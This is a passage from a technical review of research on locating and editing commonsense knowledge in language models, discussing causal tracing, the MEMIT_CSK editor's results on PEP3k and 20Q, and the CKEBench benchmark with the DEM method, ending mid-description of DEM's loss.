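The last row alone could account for some of the disagreement. An average can have a clear peak even if many individual items peak elsewhere. Many of the facts that Hase and colleagues traced in GPT-J peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods usually change. Facts therefore also look dispersed when counted individually. Huang and colleagues' count of everyday items should be compared with a similar count of individual facts, and it is not obvious that common sense would be more scattered.

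The form of the answer probably matters as well. In *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics as the model completed each one as a formula, a description in words, and a calculation with particular numbers. In GPT-J, the AIE peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions, and at layers 13 to 15 for calculations. Three newer models showed the same order, although the gap was smaller in LLaMA-3-8B, with peaks at layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16.

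These are not commonsense statements, and the researchers traced only MLP layers. Their 1,000 examples per form are only 200 distinct examples, each repeated five times. But the experiment holds the model and the rule constant, which neither of the commonsense studies does. If asking about the same rule in another form can move the peak by about ten layers, asking for a sentence instead of a label could plausibly have a similar effect.

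Alternatively, the two formats may draw on different kinds of learning. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria. One set of texts stated the facts directly, while the other only implied them, for example by giving several cities different colors and then saying that the capital of Andoria has the same color as Copperton.

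LLaMA 3 8B answered simple questions perfectly whether it was trained on the direct or the indirect texts. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 98.8% after training on the indirect texts and 58.2% after training on the direct ones. Models trained on the direct texts also assigned "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same words without "not", so they seem to have learned mainly that the two names occur together.

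To locate this learning, the researchers reset layers to their weights from before fine-tuning, gradually increasing the number of layers they reset. After training on the direct texts, answers to simple questions depended on the middle layers, while multiple-choice performance depended on the lowest third of the layers. After training on the indirect texts, both depended on the lowest third.

This might fit the commonsense results. A model may get quite far in continuing a familiar kind of sentence by using words that often occur together, but judging "Soil absorbs fire" to be false requires more. Written answers would then depend more on the middle layers, and labels more on the early ones. This is speculative, because Zhang and colleagues studied a few invented facts that the models had only just learned, and they did not use causal tracing.

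The last few characters of a prompt can affect comparisons between layers. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from 24 benchmarks and measured what share of the hidden state at the last token was close to zero. In the lowest layers, PIQA, a test of physical common sense, had one of the highest shares, while CommonsenseQA and SIQA, which test general and social common sense, had some of the lowest. When they added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the differences shrank and the order of the benchmarks changed considerably (the rank correlation with the original order was 0.37). This measure is descriptive and does not show what causes an answer, but the result is a good reason to be suspicious of any difference between layers when the prompts end differently, as they do in the two commonsense studies.

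### Reading plausibility from a single layer

The approach in Lepori and colleagues' work is to ask where plausibility can be read from the hidden states, instead of which states the answer depends on. They took matched sentences from two categories, such as someone chilling a drink with ice (probable) and with fire (impossible), and recorded the hidden state at the final full stop. Subtracting one state from the other and averaging over $N$ pairs gives a *modal difference vector*:

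$$\bar v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(r_j^{+} - r_j^{-}\right).$$

Here $r_j^{+}$ and $r_j^{-}$ are the hidden states for the more and the less plausible sentence of pair $j$. To classify a new pair, the researchers take the dot product of each sentence's hidden state with $\bar v$ and label the sentence with the higher score as more plausible. They do all this at one layer, which they choose by testing on held-out pairs.

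In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these vectors matched or beat string probabilities, including on new datasets with other kinds of impossibility. They also captured degrees of plausibility. The researchers used them with Gemma-2-9B to predict what share of people would call an event possible. The predictions were 94% for staying awake for five hours, 67% for five days and 25% for five years, and the actual figures were 100%, 53% and 5%. Predictions based on sentence probability were about 60% for all three.

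A good deal of information about plausibility is available at one token in one layer, along a few directions. That layer may not be where the information is stored, because each hidden state contains the contributions of all the layers below, and knowledge that many layers supply together can still be easy to read from a single layer. Lepori and colleagues report preliminary evidence that adding the vectors to a model's hidden states changes its output, which would mean that the model uses these directions.

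Subtler distinctions appear in later layers. The vectors first separated inconceivable events from all the others, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The mix of events in a dataset could therefore shift the results of a study like Gupta and colleagues'. A model might detect the gross mismatch between subject and verb in "a tree kicked a ball" in early layers, while a set of merely unusual events might well produce later peaks.

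The results were much weaker in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, which include every version of GPT-2. In these models, string probabilities distinguished probable from inconceivable events better than the vectors did. GPT-2 XL may represent plausibility too poorly to show how larger models store it.

### Attention in everyday reasoning

Some recent evidence supports Huang and colleagues' view that attention matters. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios, such as one where a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around. They then examined the attention heads, the parallel units in each attention layer.

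For each scenario, they changed either a relation that matters to the answer (north to south) or a detail that shouldn't matter (the painting to a mountain). They copied the activity of one attention head at a time from a run on the changed version into a run on the original and measured how the answer shifted. Some heads responded mainly to the relation. Others responded mainly to the detail, and these tended to be in earlier layers.

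Switching off the heads that responded to details reduced the models' accuracy and their agreement with human answers more than switching off the heads that responded to relations or heads picked at random. The details also had a large effect on people's answers. When a stove is turned on while coffee stands on the table, 79% of participants said the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of a stew.

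If models handle everyday situations this way, there may be no single piece of knowledge about food on tables for a tracing experiment to find. But Studdiford and Lupyan did not test MLP layers or compare their scenarios with facts. Their scenarios also consist of several sentences, and a model needs attention to combine sentences on any topic. In Meng and colleagues' account, facts also reach the end of the prompt through attention. The finding that attention matters for everyday reasoning therefore does not show that common sense is stored more diffusely than facts.

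### Does tracing show where to edit?

Where knowledge is stored might not matter much for editing it. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact was almost no help in working out where best to edit it. They wondered whether the two tasks were too different, since tracing restores a right answer and editing usually installs a wrong one. So they tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, making the model more confident of it, or making the model produce the right answer even with noise added to the subject.

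Tracing helped most on this last task, which closely resembles causal tracing. But across all the tasks and four editing methods, the tracing results explained at most 3.2% of the variation in success beyond what the choice of layer explained. Tracing was also a poor guide in GPT-2 XL, the larger of the two models that Gupta and colleagues used.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same hidden state. ROME's average score for installing a new fact in GPT-J was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, tracing shows where information is during a run, not necessarily where an editor can best change it. They studied only facts and caution that other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

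Gupta and colleagues' own results hint at the same thing. When they corrupted the object in PEP3k statements, the AIE in GPT-2 XL was highest at layer 12, but their best edits at the object changed layers 3 to 5.

The study of mathematical and physical rules might seem to point the other way. Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared editing all three forms of a rule in one fixed range of layers with editing each form in the layers where tracing had found it. Editing where tracing had found each form raised the score for applying an edited rule to new numbers from 50.6% to 63.9% in Qwen2-7B and from 35.5% to 40.4% in LLaMA-3-8B.

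I think these results are compatible, because Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer matters a great deal. Knowing where tracing peaked for a particular fact didn't help, but an average over many items of the same kind may still point to a good range of layers. The evidence would be more convincing if Wang, Zhao and colleagues had also tried middle and late layers that tracing did not favor.

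Common sense could be spread across the whole model and still be editable in a few places, so diffuse storage alone does not justify editing more layers.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A test of whether common sense is stored more diffusely than facts would trace both in the same model weights, using the same two prompt formats. Each item would appear once as a statement to label True or False and once as a prompt to complete, and all prompts in a given format would end in the same words. If the model needs fine-tuning to use the labels, the training set should include both facts and everyday statements.

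The two groups of items also need to be equally easy for the model. They should include only items the model gets right in the clean run, and they should match in how confident the model is and how much the noise lowers that confidence. The corrupted text should have the same length and grammatical role in both groups. For written answers, recovery should be the change in the answer's probability, summed over the acceptable answers if there is more than one.

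It would also help to define "diffuse" with a number. Let $r_l$ be the recovery from restoring the MLP or attention contribution at layer $l$, with negative values set to zero, and let $p_l$ be that layer's share of the total. A common measure of spread is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_l p_l \ln p_l\right).$$

The spread is 1 if all of the recovery comes from one layer and 10 if it comes equally from ten. If one item depends entirely on layer 5 and another entirely on layer 20, each has a spread of 1, but their average profile has a spread of 2. Common sense could therefore be diffuse because each item involves many layers or because different items involve different layers. In the second case, an editor could still make small changes if it chose the layers separately for each item. Random variation increases the measured spread, so each trace would need many repetitions with fresh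 noise.

If common sense is more diffuse, it should spread across more layers than facts do in both formats. If the format is responsible, facts should also spread out when the model has to write a sentence. None of these studies ran this comparison. I expect the format to explain a good part of the disagreement, given how far the peak for a mathematical rule moved when only its form changed.

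## Can MEMIT be adapted to repair plausibility judgments?

Gupta and colleagues adapted MEMIT to correct a model's True/False judgments of everyday statements, calling their version MEMIT_CSK, for "commonsense knowledge". In their tests, it corrected most of the mistakes they targeted and beat further fine-tuning by a wide margin. It did much worse on related statements. On one of the two datasets, the edit changed about four in ten answers that should have stayed the same.

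### The task and the data

Before tracing GPT-2, the researchers fine-tuned it to answer True or False, a step they call base fine-tuning. They then use MEMIT_CSK to try to correct the mistakes this model still makes. They compare this method with "repair fine-tuning", which trains the model further on those same mistakes.

The statements come from PEP3k and 20Q. A version of GPT-3 turned each triple into a sentence, so that "man swallow paintball" became "A man swallows a paintball". Porada and colleagues had divided each dataset into a validation half and a test half. Gupta and colleagues used 80% of the validation half for base fine-tuning and the other 20% to choose the editor's settings, and kept the test half for the final evaluation.

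| | Base fine-tuning | Choosing settings | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k | 1,225 | 306 | 1,531 |
| 20Q | 2,006 | 507 | 2,548 |

In the final evaluation, the editor receives every statement that the model got wrong, along with the right label, and writes the corrections into the weights. In an ordinary test, by contrast, the model has to label statements without having seen the answers. The researchers call their approach "configuration generalization" because only the settings have to carry over from one set of statements to another.

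This test is useful in practice because searching for good settings takes a long time, and someone who wants to correct a model as errors turn up would need settings that already work. But a high score in this evaluation doesn't show that the model's common sense has improved beyond the edited statements, since a lookup table containing the corrections would score 100%.

### Choosing a token and layers

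MEMIT makes its edits at the last token of the subject. MEMIT_CSK can also make them at the last token of the verb or the object, because a plausibility judgment depends on all three. At each of these positions, MEMIT_CSK searches for a new hidden state that makes the correct label, True or False, more probable, whereas MEMIT does this for an answer such as "Paris".

An edit can depend only on the words up to the token where it is applied. An edit at "soil" or "absorbs" therefore cannot depend on whether the object is "oil" or "fire". The model has not processed the whole statement until the end of the object.

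The other change is in how the method chooses which layers to edit. Plain MEMIT finds the MLP layer with the highest average indirect effect (AIE) and edits that layer and the four before it. This ignores the AIE of those four layers and leaves out the layers just after the peak. MEMIT_CSK therefore also considers the window of layers with the highest average AIE.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with invented AIE values. These rise in steps of 0.1 from zero at layer 1 to 0.3 at layer 4, jump to 0.5 at layer 5, and then fall slowly, with 0.4 at layers 6 and 7 and 0.3 at layer 8. The peak is at layer 5, so plain MEMIT would edit layers 1 to 5, where the average is 0.22. The average is highest for layers 4 to 8:

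$$\frac{0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3}{5} = 0.38.$$

MEMIT_CSK would try both windows. It also tries windows of three layers and windows shifted by one layer. For edits at the object it adds the first few layers of the model, because tracing had shown a small extra peak there. The setting that gives the best score on the validation data wins. For GPT-2 XL on PEP3k, the candidates and winners were:

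| Edited token | Plain MEMIT's rule | Highest average, 3 layers | Highest average, 5 layers | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 1–5 | 4–6 | 2–6 | 1–5 |
| Verb | 1–5 | 5–7 | 3–7 | 6–8 |
| Object | 8–12 | 10–12 | 9–13 | 3–5 |

None of the best-performing windows has the highest average. The best window for the verb is one layer off, and the best window for the object is well below the region that tracing identified. MEMIT_CSK is in effect a search over tokens and layers that uses tracing to narrow the options.

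Later studies of factual edits also found that tracing is only a rough guide to where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, DiffuGPT-m, tracing effects were strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits worked best at the last. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses which layers to edit by analysing gradients, the quantities that guide training. This worked better than causal mediation analysis, the family of methods that includes causal tracing, and choosing at random worked worst.

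On the validation data, the best MEMIT_CSK settings for GPT-2 XL scored 95.09 on PEP3k and 92.31 on 20Q. Plain MEMIT scored 90.51 and 90.32, so the gains were 4.58 and 1.99 points. (These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the model's labels are right with how many of the right labels it finds. With True and False about equally common, F1 is close to the percentage of right answers.)

These gains are slightly overstated. The search included plain MEMIT's own rule, so it was unlikely to do worse than plain MEMIT on the data used to choose the setting. The gains are also small, at about 14 of 306 statements and 10 of 507. On 20Q, the winning setting still edited the subject, so that gain came from the choice of layers, not the token.

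The evidence for PEP3k is better. The subject edit used the same layers as plain MEMIT. In the final evaluation, on data not used to choose the settings, it scored 84.72 and the verb edit scored 91.90, a difference of 7.18 points, or about 110 statements.

### How many judgments it repaired

The table gives the results of the final evaluation for GPT-2 XL. Efficacy is the percentage of wrong answers that a method corrected, and relapse is the percentage of right answers that it made wrong.

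| Method | PEP3k F1 | Efficacy | Relapse | 20Q F1 | Efficacy | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76.47 | 0 | 0 | 75.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, early stopping | 80.93 | 50.83 | 9.82 | 77.36 | 30.97 | 7.80 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 56.89 | 98.89 | 55.25 | 48.02 | 88.63 | 64.96 |
| Subject edit | 84.72 | 77.22 | 12.98 | 86.46 | 65.73 | 6.90 |
| Verb edit | 91.90 | 88.33 | 7.00 | 79.03 | 35.91 | 7.11 |
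| Object edit | 86.69 | 72.78 | 8.97 | 88.09 | 76.60 | 8.21 |

If $A$ is the share of right answers before the repair, $e$ the efficacy and $r$ the relapse, the share of right answers afterwards is

$$A' = A(1 - r) + (1 - A)\,e.$$

For the verb edit on PEP3k, this gives

$$0.7647 \times 0.9300 + 0.2353 \times 0.8833 \approx 0.919.$$

Before the edit, the model classified 1,171 of the 1,531 statements correctly and 360 incorrectly. The edit corrected 318 of the errors but introduced 82 new ones, which left 1,407 statements correct, or 91.9%.

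The model began with more than three times as many right answers as wrong ones, so each percentage point of relapse loses more than three times as many right answers as a point of efficacy adds. This is why fixed-length fine-tuning did so badly. On PEP3k, it corrected all but four of the 360 mistakes but also turned about 647 right answers into wrong ones.

Fixed-length fine-tuning and the editor each used the settings that had worked best on the validation data. The early-stopping version of fine-tuning had an advantage because the researchers trained it for up to ten passes and kept the checkpoint that scored best on the final evaluation. It still scored 10.97 points below the best edit on PEP3k and 10.73 points below it on 20Q. For the smaller GPT-2 Large, the gap was 8.16 points on both datasets.

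The gap might be smaller with a stronger fine-tuning baseline. Both versions of fine-tuning train on the model's mistakes, and Gupta and colleagues do not report mixing in statements the model already judged correctly, a common way to keep fine-tuning from damaging those judgments. MEMIT has similar protection built in through $C_0$.

The 20Q result also needs a correction. The paper's text says the object edit did best on the validation data, but its table gives 92.31 for the subject edit and 91.12 for the object edit. By their own rule, the researchers should have chosen the subject edit for the final evaluation, where it scored 86.46 compared with 88.09 for the object edit. The corrected lead over early-stopped fine-tuning is 9.10 points, which is still large.

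Gupta and colleagues leave open why the verb works best on PEP3k and worst on 20Q, where it corrected only about a third of the mistakes. PEP3k uses concrete verbs such as "swallow", while 20Q includes more general ones such as "make", which are probably harder to edit cleanly. Anyone applying the method to a new dataset would have to search for the best token again.

In one of their smaller experiments, with GPT-2 Large on PEP3k, stopping MEMIT's search for the new hidden state as soon as the right label reached a probability of 70% gave an efficacy of only 53.95%. Stopping at 92.5% raised it to 90.79%. This makes sense because the weight update usually produces only part of the requested change, so a target that only just produces the right label leaves no margin.

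### Related statements in the PROBE SET

A useful correction should also reach statements that mean nearly the same thing and leave others alone. The researchers call this "semantic generalization". To test it they built the PROBE SET, starting from the statements in the final evaluation that both GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL had got wrong, 265 from PEP3k and 381 from 20Q. GPT-3 then wrote variants of each, usually five of each type. For "Soil absorbs oil", which is true, they include:

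| Type | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected neighbour | Soil absorbs fire | Same answer as before the edit |
| Affected neighbour | Soil absorbs grease | True |
| Affected paraphrase | Dirt soaks up oil | True |
| Affected reasoning | Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil | True |

An affected neighbour is the original statement with its subject, verb or object replaced by a synonym, while an unaffected neighbour has a different subject or object. Reasoning statements explain the right verdict in two short steps, so their correct label is always True, even when the original statement is false. The researchers removed badly formed variants and checked some of the rest by hand, but a number of the labels are doubtful.

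For GPT-2 XL, the table shows the percentage of correct answers on affected statements and the percentage of unchanged answers on unaffected ones. "Fine-tuned" refers to the early-stopping version.

| | PEP3k before | Fine-tuned | Verb edit | 20Q before | Fine-tuned | Object edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject synonym | 21.01 | 33.88 | 57.36 | 33.02 | 36.21 | 61.90 |
| Verb synonym | 23.45 | 37.50 | 34.47 | 24.78 | 34.72 | 60.37 |
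| Object synonym | 23.30 | 39.16 | 71.05 | 29.38 | 37.01 | 33.76 |
| Paraphrase | 33.64 | 39.91 | 37.41 | 33.70 | 38.27 | 47.87 |
| Reasoning | 31.13 | 55.66 | 31.13 | 39.38 | 35.41 | 41.90 |
| Average affected | 26.51 | 41.22 | 46.28 | 32.05 | 36.32 | 49.16 |
| Average unaffected | 100 | 77.09 | 58.15 | 100 | 86.95 | 84.25 |

The affected scores start far below the 50% that guessing would give because the researchers chose original statements that the models got wrong. A model that rejects "Soil absorbs oil" will probably also reject "Dirt absorbs oil". The low score for reasoning statements must have another cause, since the model calls most of them false. The cause may be that they are longer and more varied than the simple sentences the model saw in base fine-tuning.

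An average of 46.28% or 49.16% is therefore a real improvement, although still no better than random guessing. On 20Q, the object edit is clearly better than fine-tuning because it gets 13 points more of the affected statements right and changes only slightly more of the unaffected answers. The comparison is less clear on PEP3k, where the verb edit gains 5 points on affected statements but changes about 42% of the unaffected answers, compared with 23% for fine-tuning. In GPT-2 Large, the same kind of edit changed more than half of the unaffected answers.

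The subject edit on PEP3k, which is essentially plain MEMIT, arguably did better on the PROBE SET than the verb edit. It averaged 45.40% on affected statements and left 72.68% of the unaffected answers unchanged. The verb edit scored best on the edited statements but did considerably more damage to their neighbours. The researchers chose settings by F1 alone, and they might well have chosen differently if the validation data had included some neighbours.

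The scores also drop when a synonym replaces the edited word. After the verb edit on PEP3k, the model correctly judged 71.05% of the statements with a new object but only 34.47% of those with a new verb. After the object edit on 20Q, it correctly judged only 33.76% of the statements with a new object. A verb edit that corrects the model's judgment of "Soil absorbs oil" will therefore often carry over to "Soil absorbs grease" but usually not to "Soil consumes oil".

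On PEP3k, the score on the reasoning statements was 31.13% (165 of 530) both before and after the verb edit. The subject and object edits raised it by less than five percentage points. These statements are reasons for a verdict, not consequences of it, so a model could change its verdict on whether soil absorbs oil without changing its judgment of whether soil is porous. But if the edit had given the model some understanding of why soil absorbs oil, one would expect this score to improve.

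### Does the edit tell relevant from irrelevant statements?

The averages mix statements that contain the edited word with statements that don't. A fairer test of selectivity would use only statements that keep the edited word, and check whether the edit affects those with a synonym differently from those with an unrelated word. For example, after an edit at "absorbs", the test would compare how often "Soil absorbs grease" and "Soil absorbs fire" change.

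The table compares the increase in correct answers when the new word is a synonym with the share of answers that changed when it is not a synonym. Both figures come from GPT-2 XL's PROBE SET scores.

| Edit | Replaced word | Synonym: rise in right answers | Different word: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k, verb | Subject | 36 points | 41% |
| PEP3k, verb | Object | 48 points | 43% |
| PEP3k, subject | Object | 35 points | 36% |
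| 20Q, object | Subject | 29 points | 24% |
| 20Q, subject | Object | 29 points | 29% |

The numbers in each row are close, so the edits seem to have changed the model's answers to relevant and irrelevant statements by about the same amount. The comparison is rough, because the first column subtracts answers that went from right to wrong while the second counts every change. The two groups may also have started with different proportions of True and False. But an edit that distinguished grease from fire should have produced a much larger gap.

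This is roughly as expected for the verb and subject edits, because the model processes the edited word before the object. Editing at the object should help, and on 20Q it helped slightly.

Fine-tuning was even less selective by this measure. On PEP3k, the early-stopping version raised the score by 16 points when the new object was a synonym and changed 23% of the answers when it was not. MEMIT_CSK therefore generalizes better than this baseline, but much of its generalization comes from giving the new label to any statement that contains the edited word.

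Factual edits in newer models show a similar weakness. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used each of nine methods to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, such as changing the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then tested the edited model on the original prompt and on the same prompt with "is not" in place of "is".

After MEMIT edits on one common dataset, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. When Liu and colleagues used a negated statement for the edit, such as one saying that a person's mother tongue is not English, the model still answered "English" to the ordinary prompt in 81.5% of cases. They suggest that the edit links the last token of the subject to the new answer, and that the words in between have little effect.

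The effect varied greatly by dataset. On another dataset, the model gave the new answer to only 6.2% of the negated prompts. Unedited models also handle negation badly, which probably explains some of the failures. Even so, the results fit the pattern in the PROBE SET, where a correction depends more on a particular word than on the statement's meaning.

### What the tracing results show after an edit

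After the edits, Gupta and colleagues repeated causal tracing on the PEP3k validation statements that each method had corrected, about 65 for the verb edit and 68 for fine-tuning. When they corrupted the verb, the highest AIE at its last token was 0.468 in the edited model and 0.200 in the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model's pattern looked much the same as before fine-tuning. They conclude that localization improves at the place they edited, and that this strengthens the link between tracing and correction.

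But the method was almost bound to produce this result. MEMIT finds a hidden state at the last token of the verb that makes the model give the right label, then changes the weights so that the model produces that state. When the researchers later restore the state in a corrupted run, the right label becomes likely again because MEMIT selected the state for that effect. This would happen even if the model had originally stored its knowledge about soil somewhere else.

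There is also no earlier trace of these statements to compare with, because the model got them wrong before the edit and restoring a clean hidden state could not have brought back the right label. Two models both label their corrected statements properly, but their AIEs at the verb differ by more than a factor of two. This suggests that the AIE depends on how the correction got into the model. I think the AIE of 0.468 shows where the editor wrote the new judgment and is weak evidence of where the model stored its commonsense knowledge before.

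The edited model may also just be more confident. The AIE is a difference between probabilities, and a probability of 0.99 for the right label can fall and recover further than one of 0.70. Dividing the AIE by the total effect of the corruption would largely correct for this.

Another check would be to edit the same statements at the subject in one copy of the model and at the verb in another. If the peak moved with the edited position, that would show that the edit caused it. Gupta and colleagues show the new traces only for the model edited at the verb.

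The idea that a successful edit confirms a tracing result goes back to ROME. Meng and colleagues edited facts at various layers and tokens. The edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalized best around layer 18, in the region where tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. Hase and colleagues later weakened the argument by showing that, for individual facts, tracing results hardly predict which layer is best to edit.

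Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same kind of inference on truthfulness. They picked the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that the chosen heads are where truthfulness is represented.

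Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these better edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five worked as well as the full set. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence about where a model encodes a behaviour. Their experiment involves attention heads and truthfulness, but MEMIT also optimizes its edits, so the same warning very likely applies to MLP layers and plausibility.

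*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the change ROME makes to a weight matrix has a simple mathematical structure that can be used to identify the edited layer. The high AIE after a verb edit is probably similar evidence of where the edit was made, found in the model's behaviour instead of its weights.

### Has anyone repeated it on a current model?

Gupta and colleagues published the work in December 2023, when GPT-2 was already four years old. They name GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, as a natural next step, but they lacked the computing resources to test it. No one appears to have repeated the True/False experiment on a current model since.

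Reddy and Kuo came closest to a replication in 2025, when they ran MEMIT_CSK on their household edits. They also used GPT-2 XL for MEMIT_CSK, but ran the other methods on Llama 3.2 3B. MEMIT_CSK scored 0.87 for reliability, compared with 0.90 for plain MEMIT and 0.93 for AlphaEdit. These scores can't be used to rank the methods because the models differed. The test also used multiple-choice questions about unusual uses and places for household objects, not plausibility judgments.

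Other work has used newer models, but for different tasks. Huang and colleagues edited everyday knowledge in GPT-J and LLaMA-2. They used plain MEMIT as a baseline but did not test MEMIT_CSK. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also use tracing to choose groups of layers, but they edit rules from mathematics and physics. The two datasets, PEP3k and 20Q, are still in use. For example, *Plausibility Vaccine* (2025) trains small add-on modules to classify their statements. This improves plausibility judgments but does not edit particular ones.

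Liu and colleagues edited facts in a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and then gave it a True/False test on the new statements. After MEMIT's edits, the model gave the new answer in 93.4% of cases but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. Changing a model's answer may therefore not change its True/False judgment. Gupta and colleagues did not test the reverse, whether changing a judgment changes what the model writes.

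A replication on a current model could probably skip base fine-tuning, since such models can usually answer True or False when instructed. The edits would then act on judgments the model learned in ordinary training, which would remove one of the main doubts about the original experiment.

It would also make relapse much more important. Suppose a model already gets 95% of the statements right, and an edit has the same efficacy and relapse as the verb edit on PEP3k. The result would be

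$$0.95 \times 0.9300 + 0.05 \times 0.8833 \approx 0.928,$$

which is worse than no edit at all. With these rates, editing does harm whenever the model starts above about 92.7%. Relapse might well be lower in practice, because a better model would need fewer edits. But an editor for current models would have to spoil far fewer right answers than MEMIT_CSK did in GPT-2 XL.

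## Can common sense written as free text be edited?

Gupta and colleagues' editor only had to make one word, True or False, more likely. In *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues try the harder task of making a model write a particular commonsense answer as a phrase or sentence. Their Dynamics-aware Editing Method (DEM) changes both MLP and attention weights, in layers it picks separately for each prompt. DEM beat the other editors in their tests, but it scored only 60.3 out of 100 on the prompts used for the edits. Almost all of the improvement came from the MLP weights, although the researchers describe attention as crucial.

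### The task and the benchmark

In one item, the prompt is "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to" and the target is "live happily ever after". In another, the prompt is "PersonX accepts PersonY appointment, resulting in" and the target is "personX travels to appointment". After the edit, the model generates its own continuation of the prompt, and GPT-4 judges how similar it is to the target. Each target is only one of several reasonable answers, so an edit may replace one sensible continuation with another instead of correcting a mistake.

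Huang and colleagues built their collection of such items, the Commonsense Knowledge Editing Benchmark (CKEBench), from the later version of ATOMIC. Each entry there links two short pieces of text by one of 23 abbreviated relations. The researchers removed stray symbols by hand and rewrote each relation as a phrase, so that an entry reads roughly like a sentence. Here are six of the templates, with the number of entries listed for each:

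| Relation | Phrase in the prompt | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| xAttr | which means that PersonX | 19,441 |
| xNeed | which means PersonX need | 13,734 |
| xWant | as a result, PersonX wants | 7,775 |
| oReact | and personY's reaction is | 4,740 |
| HinderedBy | can be hindered by | 612 |
| ObjectUse | are used to | 311 |

The finished CKEBench benchmark has 15,600 items. The counts for all 23 relations add up to 96,234, so they presumably describe the material before filtering. The relation xAttr, for what a person is like, accounts for about a fifth of both totals. If the other relations also kept their shares, about 95% of CKEBench comes from the nine relations of the original ATOMIC, which cover people's motives, needs and reactions. The relations for objects' uses, materials, locations and properties would together make up just over 1%. A good result on CKEBench is therefore mostly a result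 about social common sense, and weak evidence about knowledge of physical objects.

Huang and colleagues describe the items as high-quality, partly because LLaMA-3 (8B) predicts their text fairly well, but predictable text can still be wrong or badly formed. The one item they show in detail, in shortened form, contains the phrase "want to to stop", and one of its test prompts still has a blank where a word should be. They report average lengths of 72 tokens for prompts and 16 for targets, but their sample prompts all have fewer than 30 tokens and are 49 to 83 characters long, so the averages may be in characters.

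The item shown in detail is about someone telling another person that they are being insolent, after which others want "to stop what they're doing". It comes with several kinds of test prompt:

| Score | Event in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Efficacy (the edit itself) | PersonX can tell PersonY that PersonY is being solipsist and insolent |
| Generalization (rewording) | PersonX can inform PersonY that they are acting solipsistic and disrespectful |
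| Specificity (another event) | PersonX asks the neighbors |
| Commonsense (a named person) | James can tell PersonY that PersonY is being solipsist and insolent |

The Commonsense score measures whether an edit made for "PersonX" also works for James or David, which is much narrower than its name suggests. The paper also mentions multiple-choice and true/false versions of the items, but its results table covers only written answers.

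### From PMET to DEM

DEM builds on *PMET* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), a refinement of MEMIT for editing facts that addresses a weakness in how MEMIT sets its target. MEMIT searches for a change to the whole hidden state, then has the MLP layers produce it. But the hidden state also contains contributions from attention and the lower layers, so the MLP weights may have to store information that belongs elsewhere.

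PMET instead searches for two additions at once, $\delta^a$ to the output of the attention layer and $\delta^m$ to the output of the MLP layer. It then discards $\delta^a$ and changes only the MLP weights, so that they produce the output with $\delta^m$ added. Including $\delta^a$ still helps, because when the researchers searched for $\delta^m$ alone, the search sometimes got stuck before it reached the desired answer. After 10,000 factual edits to GPT-J, leaving $\delta^a$ out of the search lowered the score on reworded prompts from 92.8 to 89.0.

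PMET also spreads the change over the layers differently. When layers 3 to 8 are edited, MEMIT has layer 3 produce a sixth of the change (17%). PMET divides by the square root of the number of remaining layers, so layer 3 produces $1/\sqrt{6}$ of the change (41%). The larger share makes edits stronger but causes more side effects. When PMET used MEMIT's even spread instead, its generalization score fell from 92.8 to 78.4, while specificity rose from 71.4 to 77.3.

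DEM changes two things about PMET, namely which layers it edits and whether it also updates attention weights. It works in three steps.

DEM chooses which layers to edit separately for each item. It runs the model on the prompt and computes the cosine similarity between the input and output of each MLP and attention layer at the last token. It then selects the three layers with a similarity closest to zero, on the doubtful assumption that these contribute most. PMET instead edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J for every item.

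DEM chooses which layers to edit without considering the target answer, so it would edit the same layers for the wedding prompt whether the new ending was "live happily ever after" or "call off the wedding". All prompts for one relation end in nearly the same words, so the hidden state at the last token may reflect the template as much as the event. Huang and colleagues do not report how much the selected layers varied between items, which would show whether DEM needs to choose them separately for each item.

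**Finding the target states.** DEM then searches for additions to the MLP and attention outputs that make the target answer likely. For each kind of layer, it minimises a loss of the form

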